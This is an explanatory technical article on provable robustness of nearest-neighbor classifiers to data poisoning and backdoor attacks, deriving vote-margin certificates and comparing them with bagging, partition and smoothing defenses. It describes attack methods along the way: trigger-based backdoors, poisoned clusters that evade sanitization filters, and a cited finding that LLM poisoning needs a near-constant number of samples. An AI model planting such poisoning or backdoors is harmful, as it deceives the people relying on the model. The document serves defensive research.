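# Certified robustness of nearest-neighbor classifiers to data poisoning

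## Data poisoning, neighbor voting and certified accuracy

A nearest-neighbor classifier labels a new input by a majority vote among the training examples most similar to it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved that this vote alone guarantees that the label will stay the same when up to a certain number of training examples are corrupted, and that this number can be calculated from the vote counts.

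Jinyuan Jia, Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Zhenqiang Gong posted a first version of the paper, *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning Attacks*, in December 2020 and claimed a guarantee against data poisoning only. Yupei Liu joined them for the final version, which extended the claim to backdoor attacks and appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in June 2022.

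### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means changing, adding or removing training examples so that the resulting classifier makes mistakes. For example, Gmail's spam filter draws on users' reports, and some spammers report large amounts of spam as "not spam" to try to change what the filter blocks. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counted at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes two other documented incidents. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in under a day. In the other incident, someone submitted many near-copies of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that the service would misclassify it. In all these incidents, the operators kept updating the system on new incoming data. NIST also notes that poisoning is difficult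 in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process.

A backdoor attack is poisoning that makes the classifier give an attacker's label to inputs containing a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the sign had a particular sticker on it. One of their triggers was a yellow Post-it note. On signs without a trigger, accuracy dropped by less than 1%. This makes a backdoor harder to detect than the spam attack. The operator of a spam filter that performs badly overall will usually notice the higher error rate, but the owner of the street-sign classifier can test it on thousands of ordinary photographs and find nothing wrong.

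### Why test results are not enough

One common defense against data poisoning is to filter out suspicious training examples. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters, including one that discards any training point far from its five nearest neighbors. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters. They then designed attacks to evade the filters, for instance by placing poisoned points in tight clusters so that each one had close neighbors and looked normal. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, despite the filters.

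Researchers have only partly learned this lesson. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that only about 58% of the defenses had been tested against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and plans around it. They also reran a selection of published defenses. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only Metasift stopped the backdoor while keeping ordinary accuracy high. More than 73% of the defenses in the review had relied on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Jia and colleagues used the same two datasets, so this limitation applies to the accuracies they measured, but not to their proof, which holds for any dataset.

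A certificate is a proof that a prediction cannot change under any poisoning up to a stated size. The proof covers every training set an attacker could produce within that size, so it holds even against attacks nobody has thought of yet. It gives no guarantee for larger attacks, and for some inputs the certified size is zero.

### The two voting rules

Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges devised nearest-neighbor classification in 1951. The developers of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, classify it as "instance-based" learning. The program stores the training examples without building a general model from them, and leaves the computation until a new input arrives.

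The k-nearest-neighbors rule (kNN) takes a majority vote among the k training examples closest to the input. The radius-nearest-neighbors rule (rNN) takes a majority vote among all training examples within distance r of it. Suppose a spam filter receives a new message and finds these stored messages nearest to it (the numbers are invented):

| Stored message | Distance from the new message | Label |
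|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | spam |
| B | 1.1 | spam |
| C | 1.3 | legitimate |
| D | 1.7 | spam |
| E | 2.0 | spam |
| F | 2.4 | legitimate |
| G | 3.1 | legitimate |

With k = 5, messages A to E vote, and spam wins four to one. The vote margin, the winning label's votes minus the runner-up's, is 3. Under rNN, the number of voters depends on how many training messages lie within the radius. A radius of 1.5 includes only A, B and C, for a margin of 1, while a radius of 2.5 includes A to F, for a margin of 2. An input far from all the training data may have no voters.

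Suppose k = 5 and an attacker can make one change to the training set. The attacker could relabel A as legitimate, delete A so that F enters the top five, or add a message labeled "legitimate" at distance 0.5, which pushes E out. Each change makes the vote three to two, so the message being classified still counts as spam. A second change of the same kind reverses the result, whichever kind the attacker picks.

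A vote among five neighbors can withstand at most two such steps, even when all five agree. Five is the default in scikit-learn's *sklearn.neighbors.KNeighborsClassifier*, but Jia and colleagues set k to 5,000 in their main experiments. The guarantee assumes equal votes. Scikit-learn can also weight votes by the inverse of distance, in which case an attacker can outweigh all the other neighbors combined by planting one example almost on top of the input.

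Both rules need a distance, and the proof works with any. Jia and colleagues used the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors' coordinates. The choice of feature extractor, the function that turns an input into the vector on which distances are measured, matters more than the choice of distance. Feature extractors are often pretrained networks, but Jia and colleagues avoided those in their main experiments because an attacker might have poisoned them too. They used the histogram of oriented gradients, an old hand-designed extractor that summarizes the directions of edges in an image. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, they used CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, and certified accuracy rose considerably. This result assumes that CLIP itself was not poisoned.

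Other researchers' results suggest how much the choice of feature extractor matters. Many papers use kNN as a routine test of feature extractors. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026), for example, uses a plain majority vote among 10 or 20 neighbors. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) applies the same kind of vote to 218 classes of cuneiform sign. With k = 5, the vote was right 6.91% of the time on features from a network trained on general photographs and 14.83% of the time on features from a network trained for cuneiform. Varying k between 1 and 20 changed the better extractor's accuracy by little more than three percentage points. These tests involved no attacker, but they are relevant to certificates because features that bring examples of one class together tend to widen the vote margin as well as raise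 accuracy.

### Poisoning size

To say how much corruption a prediction survives, one needs a way to count it. Let D be the original training set and D* the poisoned one, and write |D| for the number of examples in D. The poisoning size is the smallest number of modified, added or removed examples that turns one set into the other:

S(D, D*) = max(|D|, |D*|) − |D ∩ D*|

The last term counts the examples that the two sets share. Take a training set of 100 examples.

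- Modifying one example leaves 100 in the poisoned set, of which 99 match the original, so the size is 100 − 99 = 1.
- Adding one makes 101, of which 100 match, so the size is 101 − 100 = 1.
- Removing one leaves 99, all of which match, and the larger set still has 100, so the size is 100 − 99 = 1.

More generally, if the attacker removes p original examples and adds q new ones, the formula gives the larger of p and q. Removing three examples and adding three therefore counts as 3, the same as modifying three. This makes sense because the result is the same.

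Here, an example is an input together with its label. Changing only the label counts as one modification, and so does replacing the whole image with noise, because the formula counts how many examples the attacker changes and ignores how much each one changes. The nearest-neighbor guarantee covers label flips, altered inputs, insertions and deletions, though *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes it more narrowly as a guarantee against label flipping. That paper's framework lets a defender specify how far an attacker may shift each example, but it does not cover insertions or deletions.

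The formula is symmetric in D and D*, which helps a defender who suspects that someone has already tampered with the data. If no combination of up to e changes to the available data would alter the label chosen by the vote, then the clean training set would have produced the same label, provided it is within e changes of the available data.

The measure is a count rather than a percentage, so the same e is a smaller share of a larger training set. A count is often the more natural unit for describing an attacker, who has a certain number of fake accounts or planted files. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) also states its finding about large language models as a count.

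### Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is test accuracy when nothing has been poisoned. Accuracy under a particular attack is what remains after somebody has run that attack. Jia and colleagues wanted the worst case, which they defined as

The certified accuracy CA(e) is the smallest share of test inputs that the classifier can label correctly when it is built on a training set D* with S(D, D*) ≤ e.

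At e = 0, the attacker can do nothing, so CA(0) is the clean accuracy. As e grows, the minimum is taken over more training sets, so CA(e) cannot increase. For backdoor attacks, the definition is the same, except that the test inputs carry the trigger.

Researchers cannot compute the minimum accuracy by trying every poisoned training set, so they prove a lower bound on it. In the reported results, certified accuracy means this lower bound. The simplest way to get one is to count the test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose predicted labels provably cannot change at size e.

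The accuracy left after any attack of size at most e is an upper bound on CA(e), because the attack produces one of the training sets over which the minimum is taken. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test inputs right when trained on clean data and 70 right after the strongest attack tried so far at some size, and a proof guarantees 50 against any attack of that size. The true worst-case accuracy is then between 50% and 70%, and only the 50% is safe to rely on. A stronger attack or a better proof would narrow this range.

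Certified accuracy is a minimum over possible poisoned training sets, and the attacker must use the same set against all the test inputs. Checking each input as though the attacker could spend the whole budget on it alone gives a valid but pessimistic bound. For rNN, some of the difference can be recovered.

### Why a wide vote margin survives

Suppose label a leads a vote and label b is the runner-up. One corrupted voter does the most damage by switching from a to b, which takes one vote from a and adds one to b, so the margin shrinks by 2. If each poisoned training example can corrupt at most m voters, then e poisoned examples shrink the margin by at most 2 × m × e. Label a still wins as long as 2 × m × e is smaller than the original margin.

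The argument holds for any kind of voter. According to Rose and Oprea, the most popular way to get provable robustness against poisoning is to train many models, each on a different part or random sample of the training data, and let them vote. Bagging and partition aggregation both work this way. The defender has to train all those models, and m can be larger than 1 because a single training example may be in the samples of several models.

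Nearest-neighbor classifiers already predict by voting among training examples, so they don't need a trained ensemble. Adding an example displaces at most one of the top k neighbors, deleting one brings in at most one new neighbor, and relabeling one changes only its own vote. So m is 1, the smallest value at which an attacker can do any harm. The margin in the spam example is 3, and one poisoned message can reduce it by at most 2, so the label doesn't change. If each poisoned message could corrupt two voters, the margin could fall by 4, and the argument would no longer guarantee the label.

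Robustness to poisoning depends on the margin of the neighbors' vote. When five neighbors split three to two, the margin is 1, and an attacker can reverse the result by relabeling one neighbor on the winning side.

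## The proofs for one prediction and for groups of predictions

One poisoned training example can shrink the vote margin by at most 2. Jia and colleagues turn this into an exact count in their Theorem 1. Let a be the winning label, b the runner-up, and s_a and s_b their numbers of votes. Let I(a > b) be 1 if a would win a tie against b, and 0 if it would lose one. Then kNN and rNN both keep the label a for every poisoned training set D* with

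S(D, D*) ≤ ⌈(s_a − s_b + I(a > b)) / 2⌉ − 1

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.

### Why one poisoned example moves at most one vote

Suppose the attacker removes p examples and adds q. The poisoning size e is the larger of p and q. A modified example counts as one removal and one addition.

Under rNN, whether an example votes depends only on its own distance from the input. At most p voters disappear and at most q new ones appear, so label a loses at most e votes and no other label gains more than e.

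The kNN case takes one more step, because removing a neighbor lets another example in and adding one pushes another out. There are always k voters, so the number of neighbors that leave equals the number that enter. If an original example from outside the old top k has moved in, every surviving member of the old top k is closer than that example and still votes. The only voters that left are therefore the ones the attacker removed, at most p. If no original example has moved in, every newcomer is an example the attacker added, and there are at most q of those. In both cases, at most e voters change.

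After the attack, the margin of a over b is therefore at least s_a − s_b − 2e. The prediction remains a if this bound is at least 0 when a wins ties, or at least 1 when it loses them. The theorem's formula combines these two conditions. The published proof compares only a and b, but a third label can't do better than b. If it has as many votes as b, it ranks below b in a tie. If it has fewer, the gap of at least one vote cancels any advantage it has in ties.

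For example, if k = 11 and the votes are 8, 2 and 1, the margin is 6. If a wins ties, the formula gives ⌈7/2⌉ − 1 = 3, because three poisoned examples can at worst bring the vote to 5–5, which a wins. If a loses ties, the formula gives ⌈6/2⌉ − 1 = 2, because a third poisoned example could bring the vote to 5–5, which a would lose.

### Ties between equally distant neighbors

The kNN argument relies on the surviving examples keeping their order. Suppose four training examples are the same distance from the input and only one of the k voting places is left. Jia and colleagues say most kNN programs would pick one of the four at random. The label could then change between two runs even without an attack.

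They replace the random choice with a fixed ranking in which the order of two clean examples never depends on the poisoned ones. One such ranking orders examples by a cryptographic hash, such as SHA-1, of their features and label, with larger values first. An attacker can still craft an example that ranks high, but the proof already allows for new examples anywhere in the order. Exact duplicates have the same hash, which is harmless because they also have the same label. In their experiments, Jia and colleagues ranked examples by position in the dataset.

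*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) sets a similar condition for the hash that assigns training examples to partitions. The hash must depend only on the example itself, so that changing or reordering other examples cannot move it to another partition. The rNN rule doesn't need a ranking of examples, since every example within the radius votes, but like kNN it needs a fixed ranking of labels to settle tied votes. *Certifiable Robustness for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Fan and Koutris, 2022) handles ties more strictly and does not certify any input for which a tie is possible. In the example with 11 voters, the certificate would then cover one fewer poisoned example whenever label a wins ties.

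### The bound is exact for a single input

Theorem 1 gives the largest number that can be proved if the attacker may alter features and labels freely. Suppose the attacker relabels ⌈(s_a − s_b + I(a > b))/2⌉ of a's voters as b, one more than the theorem allows. Each relabeling moves one vote from a to b, so the margin falls by at least s_a − s_b + I(a > b) in total. If b wins ties, the margin is then at most 0, so b wins. If a wins ties, the margin is at most −1, so b still wins.

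This attack needs to change almost nothing but labels. Relabeling an example also changes its hash, which could make it lose a tie with equally distant examples, but an attacker who controls the features can avoid this by moving the example closer to the input. So for one input, an attacker who can rewrite whole images is hardly more dangerous than one who can only relabel them. Improving on Theorem 1 requires assuming a weaker attacker or considering several inputs together.

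### Possibly poisoned data and attackers who only add

Jia and colleagues state the theorem in terms of the clean training set, which a defender may not have. The next two results are derived from their proof but are not theorems in their paper.

Because poisoning size is symmetric, the defender can apply the same formula to the votes in the possibly poisoned set. If label a has 8 votes there, the other two labels have 2 and 1, and ties go to a, then the clean set also gives a as long as the attacker made at most three changes. The defender then knows that poisoning didn't change this prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong because the clean classifier can make mistakes too.

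The other result concerns an attacker who can add examples but can't change or remove existing ones, such as someone who posts to a website the defender will later scrape. Under rNN, an added example can give b one vote but can't take one from a, so the margin falls by at most 1. Under kNN, it can also push out one of a's voters, so the margin can fall by 2. For the same margin, rNN therefore tolerates about twice as many added examples. With a margin of 6, rNN withstands 6 additions if a wins ties and 5 if it doesn't, while the guarantee for kNN remains 3 if a wins ties and 2 if it doesn't.

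A defender using kNN can recover some of this difference by examining neighbors beyond the k nearest. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, call a prediction robust if deleting any n or fewer examples from the possibly poisoned training set leaves it unchanged. This definition fits an attacker who only added up to n examples, because deleting those examples restores the clean set. For a fixed k, their quick check takes the k + n nearest neighbors, deletes n voters for the winning label, and tests whether that label still wins.

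Consider the spam filter with k = 5, where the five nearest messages voted four to one for spam and the next two were legitimate. For n = 2, the seven nearest messages include four spam and three legitimate. Deleting two spam messages leaves a two-to-three vote, so the check fails. If the sixth and seventh messages had been spam, the count would be six to one, and four to one after the deletions, so the check would succeed. Theorem 1 gives a guarantee of 1 in both situations, because it uses only the votes of the top five. (Li and colleagues also cover the case in which the program chooses k from the poisoned data, which Theorem 1 does not.)

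### From one input to a test set

Theorem 2 turns these guarantees into a lower bound on certified accuracy, CA(e). For each test input i, let e_i* be the number that Theorem 1 gives. Then CA(e) is at least the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have e_i* ≥ e.

Suppose a test set has five inputs. The classifier gets one wrong, and that input never counts toward certified accuracy, however wide its margin. The other four have guarantees of 0, 1, 3 and 3, so the certified accuracy is 80% at e = 0, 60% at e = 1, 40% at e = 2 and e = 3, and zero from e = 4 on.

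This bound can be far too low, because it lets the attacker use a different poisoned training set for every test input. Jia and colleagues give the example of two test inputs where the attacker can change either prediction but not both. Certifying each prediction separately gives a certified accuracy of zero, although at least one of them will always be right.

### Sharing one budget across a group

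Theorem 3 recovers some of this loss for rNN. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) later derived a certificate of this kind for bagging. They knew of no earlier one against poisoning.

The theorem applies to a group of test inputs whose predicted labels are all different. Suppose the group contains one image classified as a 3 and another classified as a 7. A training example labeled 3 can vote for the predicted label of the first image but not of the second, so removing it can take away such a vote only from the first. The attacker can remove at most e examples, so the group loses at most e votes for its predicted labels in total.

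The attacker can also add up to e examples. The proof makes the most pessimistic assumption about these, that all of them vote for the runner-up of every member. To change a prediction that was correct, the attacker must then make up the rest of the margin by removals:

removal cost = max(s_a − s_b − e + I(a > b), 0)

A prediction that was already wrong requires no changes to the training data. In the worst case, the attacker starts with the predictions in the group that take the fewest changes to flip and continues until the next one would push the total above e. The theorem certifies that at least as many predictions will be correct as remain after this attack. It can't identify which ones, since the attacker might choose other targets.

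Suppose three inputs are classified correctly with margins of 5, 5 and 4, ties would go against the correct label, and e = 3. Changing the three predictions takes 2, 2 and 1 removals respectively. The attacker can make three removals, which is enough to change two of the predictions, but changing all three would take five. So at least one stays correct whatever the attacker does. Theorem 1 guarantees these predictions only up to poisoning sizes of 2, 2 and 1, so it certifies none of them individually at e = 3.

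This works only if the members are in order of removal cost. Jia and colleagues order them by margin and state that the costs follow the same order, but members with equal margins can have different costs because of the tie term. Suppose e = 2 and a group has two correctly classified members, each with a margin of 4. One loses ties and has a removal cost of 2, while the other wins ties and has a removal cost of 3. Their formula adds up costs from the end of the list. If the member with cost 3 is last, its cost alone exceeds the budget and the formula certifies both members, even though the attacker can change the other prediction by relabeling two of its voters. Sorting by removal cost fixes the error without changing the rest of the proof.

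The argument fails for kNN because an added example that enters a neighborhood pushes another one out. Suppose two test inputs are close together, and the classifier predicts 3 for one and 7 for the other. One added example can enter both neighborhoods, displacing a neighbor labeled 3 from the first and a neighbor labeled 7 from the second. Both predicted labels lose a vote even though the attacker removed nothing, so the limit of e lost votes for the whole group no longer holds.

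Even for rNN, the bound isn't tight, because an added example has one label and one location, and it can't vote on two inputs that are more than 2r apart. If the three inputs in the example with margins of 5, 5 and 4 were that far apart, the attacker's three additions and three removals could reduce the three margins by 6 votes in total. Changing the third prediction would take 4 of those votes, leaving 2, and changing either of the others would take 5. Two of the three predictions would therefore stay the same, while Theorem 3 guarantees only one.

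### Dividing the test set with ISLAND

A group can have at most one member per class, so MNIST, with 10,000 test images and ten classes, needs at least 1,000 groups. Under Theorem 4, the defender can split the test set into separate groups, apply Theorem 3 to each, and average the results, weighting each group by its size. This again overstates the attacker's power, because the proof assumes that the attacker can use all e poisoned examples against every group.

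The defender is free to choose the groups, and some choices certify more than others. Jia and colleagues compare random groups with a method they call ISLAND (for "isolation and division"), which works as follows for a given e:

1. Find the inputs that no grouping can help, namely those that the classifier gets wrong or whose removal cost is zero. Put each in a group of its own, where it counts as uncertified.
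2. Find the inputs that Theorem 1 already certifies at size e. Put each of these in its own group too, where it counts as certified.
3. From the remaining inputs, take the one with the highest removal cost for each predicted label, and make these a group. Skip any label that has no inputs left.
4. Repeat step 3 until every input has a group, then apply Theorem 3 to each group.

Steps 1 and 2 free up places in the groups by leaving out inputs that are certain to fail or certain to survive. Grouping does not help these inputs, and each would take the place of another input with the same predicted label.

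Step 3 groups inputs whose predictions are hard to change, so that the attacker cannot change all of them. Suppose the attacker can make e = 4 alterations to the training data, and each of two labels has one input whose prediction takes 3 alterations to change and one whose prediction takes 1. ISLAND puts the two inputs that need 3 alterations in one group and the two that need 1 in another. The attacker can change only one prediction in the first group but both in the second, so one of the four inputs counts as certified. If each group instead had one input that needs 3 alterations and one that needs 1, the attacker could change both predictions in either group, and no inputs would count as certified.

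ISLAND did better than random grouping in the experiments, and joint certification raised rNN's certified accuracy on MNIST by 15.1% at 1,000 poisoned examples. ISLAND is a heuristic, and Jia and colleagues list better grouping methods as future work.

### Finding the worst attack on a whole test set

All of these results for test sets are lower bounds. Counting votes gives the exact answer for a single input, but for kNN there is probably no efficient way to compute the exact worst case for a whole test set. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2023) proved in *Training-Time Attacks against K-nearest Neighbors* that finding the best poisoning attack is NP-hard, even when k = 1 and the attacker can insert only one example. An algorithm that efficiently solved every case of an NP-hard problem could also be used to efficiently solve a large family of problems for which no efficient algorithm is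 known.

With k = 1, an inserted example becomes the nearest neighbor of every test input that is closer to it than to any existing training example. These are the test inputs for which the inserted example lies inside a ball centered on the input, with a radius equal to the distance to its nearest training example. The attacker wants a point that lies inside as many of these balls as possible, counting only the inputs whose label would change. In a fixed number of dimensions d, an algorithm can find the best point in time proportional to about n^(d+1), where n is the number of points. Vartanian and colleagues obtain their hardness result by letting the dimension grow with the size of the problem.

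Near-optimal attacks can also take a lot of computation to find. In *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues (2023) give an algorithm for an attacker who flips labels in a two-class problem. It splits the data into small clusters so that most points share a cluster with all k of their neighbors. It tries every combination of flips within each cluster, then finds the best way to divide the budget among the clusters. On average, the damage is within εn of the maximum, where n is the number of points and ε is chosen in advance. The running time is linear in n but doubly exponential in d + k/ε. Ignoring constants, when d + k/ε is 20, the running time includes a factor of 2 to the power of about a million.

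None of this protects a classifier, because an attacker can succeed without finding the best attack. Vartanian and colleagues also built a greedy algorithm that works for any k and any budget, and found kNN vulnerable to their attacks in practice. Reducing the number of dimensions was an effective defense in their experiments.

Even certifying a single prediction is easy only because the attacker in Theorem 1 may change any e examples in any way. Fan and Koutris studied training tables that contradict their own rules, such as a rule that each customer number has only one address. Each way of deleting just enough rows to remove the contradictions gives a possible clean table, and a prediction is robust if all these tables agree on it. An efficient algorithm exists when, for any two rules, the determining columns of one (such as customer number) include all those of the other. For every set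 of rules not equivalent to one of this kind, the problem is coNP-complete even for k = 1, so an efficient algorithm is just as unlikely.

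## Comparison with bagging, partition and smoothing certificates

Bagging, partition aggregation and randomized smoothing take a vote among many trained models, called base models. How much poisoning each method can certify against depends on the share of the vote that one poisoned example can corrupt and on the vote margins that the base models produce on clean data.

### How bagging and partition aggregation certify a prediction

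Bagging trains each base model on a small random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a guarantee that holds for any type of base model. They assume that the attacker controls a base model's vote as soon as its sample contains one poisoned example. If the training set has n examples and each sample has s draws, a sample misses all e modified examples with probability (1 − e/n)^s. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

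margin > 2 × (1 − (1 − e/n)^s)

where the margin is a share of the whole vote. Nobody can prove a larger number without assuming something about the base models.

The formula uses the vote shares from models trained on every possible sample, which are far too many to train. The defender instead trains perhaps 1,000 models and uses their votes to put statistical bounds on the true vote shares. Bagging's certificates therefore come with a confidence level, which in these experiments is 99.9% for all 10,000 test images together.

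Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) uses a hash to put each training example in exactly one part, and trains one base model per part. Adding or removing an example changes one part and so at most one vote. A modification counts as two changes, because the altered example may hash to a different part, which changes both the old part and the new one. The guarantee is deterministic, like those of kNN and rNN, provided that training is deterministic too. Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seeds so that the same part always produces the same model.

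### The share of the vote that an attacker can corrupt

Jia and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, used kNN with k = 5,000, bagging with samples of 20 images, and DPA with 2,500 parts. With these settings, one modified image corrupts 1/5,000 of the kNN vote (0.02%), about 20/60,000 of the bagging vote (0.033%), and 2/2,500 of the DPA vote (0.08%).

The differences grow with the size of the attack. A thousand images are one sixtieth of the training set, and about 28.5% of bagging's samples contain at least one of them, so bagging needs a margin of 57%. The table applies the three theorems to other attacks of the same size. Its last column gives the maximum number of modifications each method can certify when all its voters agree.

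| Method | Margin needed: 1,000 modified | 1,000 added | 1,000 removed | Most modifications certifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN, k = 5,000 | 40% | 40% | 40% | about 2,500 |
| Bagging, samples of 20 | 57% | 39% | 29% | about 2,040 |
| DPA, 2,500 parts | impossible | 80% | 80% | about 625 |

DPA cannot certify any prediction against 1,000 modifications, because they can corrupt 2,000 of its 2,500 votes. The figure for bagging assumes exact vote shares. Estimating them from 1,000 trained models at 99.9% confidence lowers the figure only slightly, to about 1,940.

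kNN has an advantage over bagging only when the attacker can modify images. If the attacker can only add images, the two methods need almost the same margin, and if the attacker can only remove them, bagging needs a smaller margin than kNN.

Giving each training example a small share of the vote doesn't help if the vote margins are also narrow. Experiments are needed to determine whether 5,000 neighbors agree more often than 1,000 small models.

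### The 2022 benchmark

Jia and colleagues compared the four methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using histogram-of-oriented-gradients (HOG) features. Every method can trade clean accuracy for robustness, so they fixed k at 5,000 for kNN and tuned the other methods until clean accuracy was similar. On MNIST, this gave a radius of 4 for rNN and the settings above for bagging and DPA. On CIFAR-10, it gave a radius of 21 for rNN, samples of 300 images for bagging and 500 parts for DPA.

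Both nearest-neighbor rules had higher certified accuracy than the bagging and partition ensembles. On MNIST, at a poisoning size of e = 1,000, rNN's certified accuracy was 40.8 percentage points above DPA's. DPA's must be zero at that size, so rNN's was 40.8%. Without joint certification, rNN's would have been 15.1 points lower, at 25.7%.

The lead over bagging is less clear, because one version of the paper gives 22.9 points and another gives 33.5. If the lead was 22.9 points, bagging's certified accuracy was 17.9% and rNN led by 7.8 points without joint certification, so most of the lead came from joint certification, which bagging did not yet have. If it was 33.5 points, bagging's certified accuracy was 7.3% and rNN led by 18.4 points without joint certification.

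For backdoor attacks, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner of the test image, 5 × 5 pixels on MNIST and 10 × 10 on CIFAR-10. The results for kNN and rNN were about the same as for ordinary poisoning, because the square did not change a clean classifier's labels. The certificate covers only the poisoning of the training data. If a different trigger moved the test image close to another class, the vote could be wrong even without poisoning. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that ensembles stop backdoors under the same condition, that the trigger does not work without poisoned training data.

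### Choosing k and r

A kNN vote can never certify more than about k/2 poisoned examples, so protecting against 1,000 requires a k of at least 2,000. But a larger k brings in more distant neighbors, and more of them belong to other classes. Jia and colleagues found that smaller values of k and r gave higher clean accuracy, but certified accuracy then fell faster as the number of poisoned examples grew.

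CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, so k = 5,000 is the size of a class. For a unanimous vote, every image of the right class would have to be closer to the test image than any image of another class. In that case, a larger k would only add votes for other classes.

Bagging and DPA involve a similar tradeoff. Larger samples in bagging, or fewer parts in DPA, give each base model more training data but let each poisoned example affect a larger share of the votes. On CIFAR-10, the tuned settings limit bagging's certificate to about 115 modifications and DPA's to about 125, even when the vote is unanimous, while the limit for kNN is still about 2,500.

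### What the ensembles do with their own networks

The benchmark does not show how the methods compare when each uses the features that suit it best. Bagging and DPA can use any base model, including a deep network that learns features from pixels, but fixed HOG features remove that advantage. To match the clean accuracy of kNN with k = 5,000 on MNIST, the ensembles also had to use very small training sets, with 20 images per bagging sample and about 24 per DPA part, or roughly two of each digit.

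Even so, small parts can work well with networks trained on pixels. Levine and Feizi split MNIST into 3,000 parts of about 20 images. The average base model was right only 49.54% of the time, but the vote was right 93.36% of the time. At least half of the test images were certified against 509 additions or removals, or about 254 modifications. With 1,200 parts, the vote was right 95.85% of the time, and at least half of the test images were certified against 448 additions or removals. Training took about 0.3 minutes per part on one GPU, so 3,000 parts need roughly 13 hours, while kNN needs no training.

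In the bagging paper, Jia and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST at e = 100, using convolutional networks and samples of 100 images. This is far above rNN's 40.8%, but rNN's figure is for e = 1,000, an attack ten times larger. The bagging ensemble can certify against at most about 414 modifications. It could certify nothing at e = 1,000, because about 81% of its samples would contain a poisoned image. These two results don't show which method is better at either poisoning size.

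The ranking of DPA and bagging also depends on whether modifying an example counts as one change or two. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) compared published results on CIFAR-10 in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. DPA certified more than 46% of test images against 10 poisoned examples and about 34% against 20, while bagging certified below 40% and 25%, respectively. The DPA figures count additions and removals, so 10 modifications count as 20 changes. Against 10 modifications, DPA therefore certifies about 34%, and its lead over bagging may disappear.

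### Better ways to divide the data

Wang and colleagues later introduced Finite Aggregation, which reduces the damage that one poisoned example can do to an ensemble. It splits the data into smaller parts and gives each part to several base models. One example still reaches the same share of the models, because there are more of them in total. The gain comes from checking how those particular models vote. Suppose an example reaches ten models, of which six vote for the winning label, two for the runner-up and two for other labels. The attacker can gain two votes of margin from each of the first six, one from each of the last two and none from the models that already support the runner-up, for a total of 14. A cruder count would allow two votes for every model, or 20. Compared with DPA at the same clean accuracy, Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points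 on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on a dataset of German traffic signs.

Ordinary bagging has another weakness, which is that chance may put one training example in many samples. The hash bagging of Chen and colleagues replaces the random draw with hashes that limit how many samples any example can enter. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 50 base models, each trained on one fiftieth of the data, against an attacker who could make ten additions or removals. Certified accuracy was zero for ordinary bagging and 47.05% for hash bagging. (In this setup, hash bagging is the same as DPA.)

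Chen and colleagues certified the whole test set against one shared budget, which raised the 47.05% to 51.13%. Their method looks for the set of corrupted models that would change the most correct predictions. Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so they solve the problem for small groups of test images and add up the damage. Jia and colleagues do much the same for rNN, except that images with the same predicted label cannot share a group. The gain of about four points is smaller than the 15.1 points for rNN on MNIST, but the datasets and attack sizes are too different for a direct comparison.

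Chen and colleagues also object that nearest-neighbor methods might not scale to large tasks and only work where nearby examples tend to share a label. An ensemble can use whatever model suits the task. The objection to the classifier is fair, but it does not affect the proof of robustness.

Run-Off Election, which Keivan Rezaei and colleagues published in 2023, adds a second round of voting between the two leading labels, so models that first chose another label can still help decide the result.

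Such improvements may have a limit. Suppose a learner needs at least m clean examples to classify an input correctly. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that a training set of n examples can then tolerate at most a number of poisoned examples proportional to n/m. If so, DPA and Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided that their base models learn from as few examples as possible. Defenses within a constant factor of the best can still differ as much as those in the table above, where DPA's limit is about a quarter of kNN's.

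### Smoothing limits how far the data can change

Randomized smoothing adds noise to the training data, trains a model on each noisy copy and takes a vote. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, the noisy versions of the clean and poisoned data look almost alike, so the vote shares cannot differ much. Most of these certificates assume a limit on how much the attacker changes the data, while the nearest-neighbor theorem allows the attacker to replace a limited number of examples with anything.

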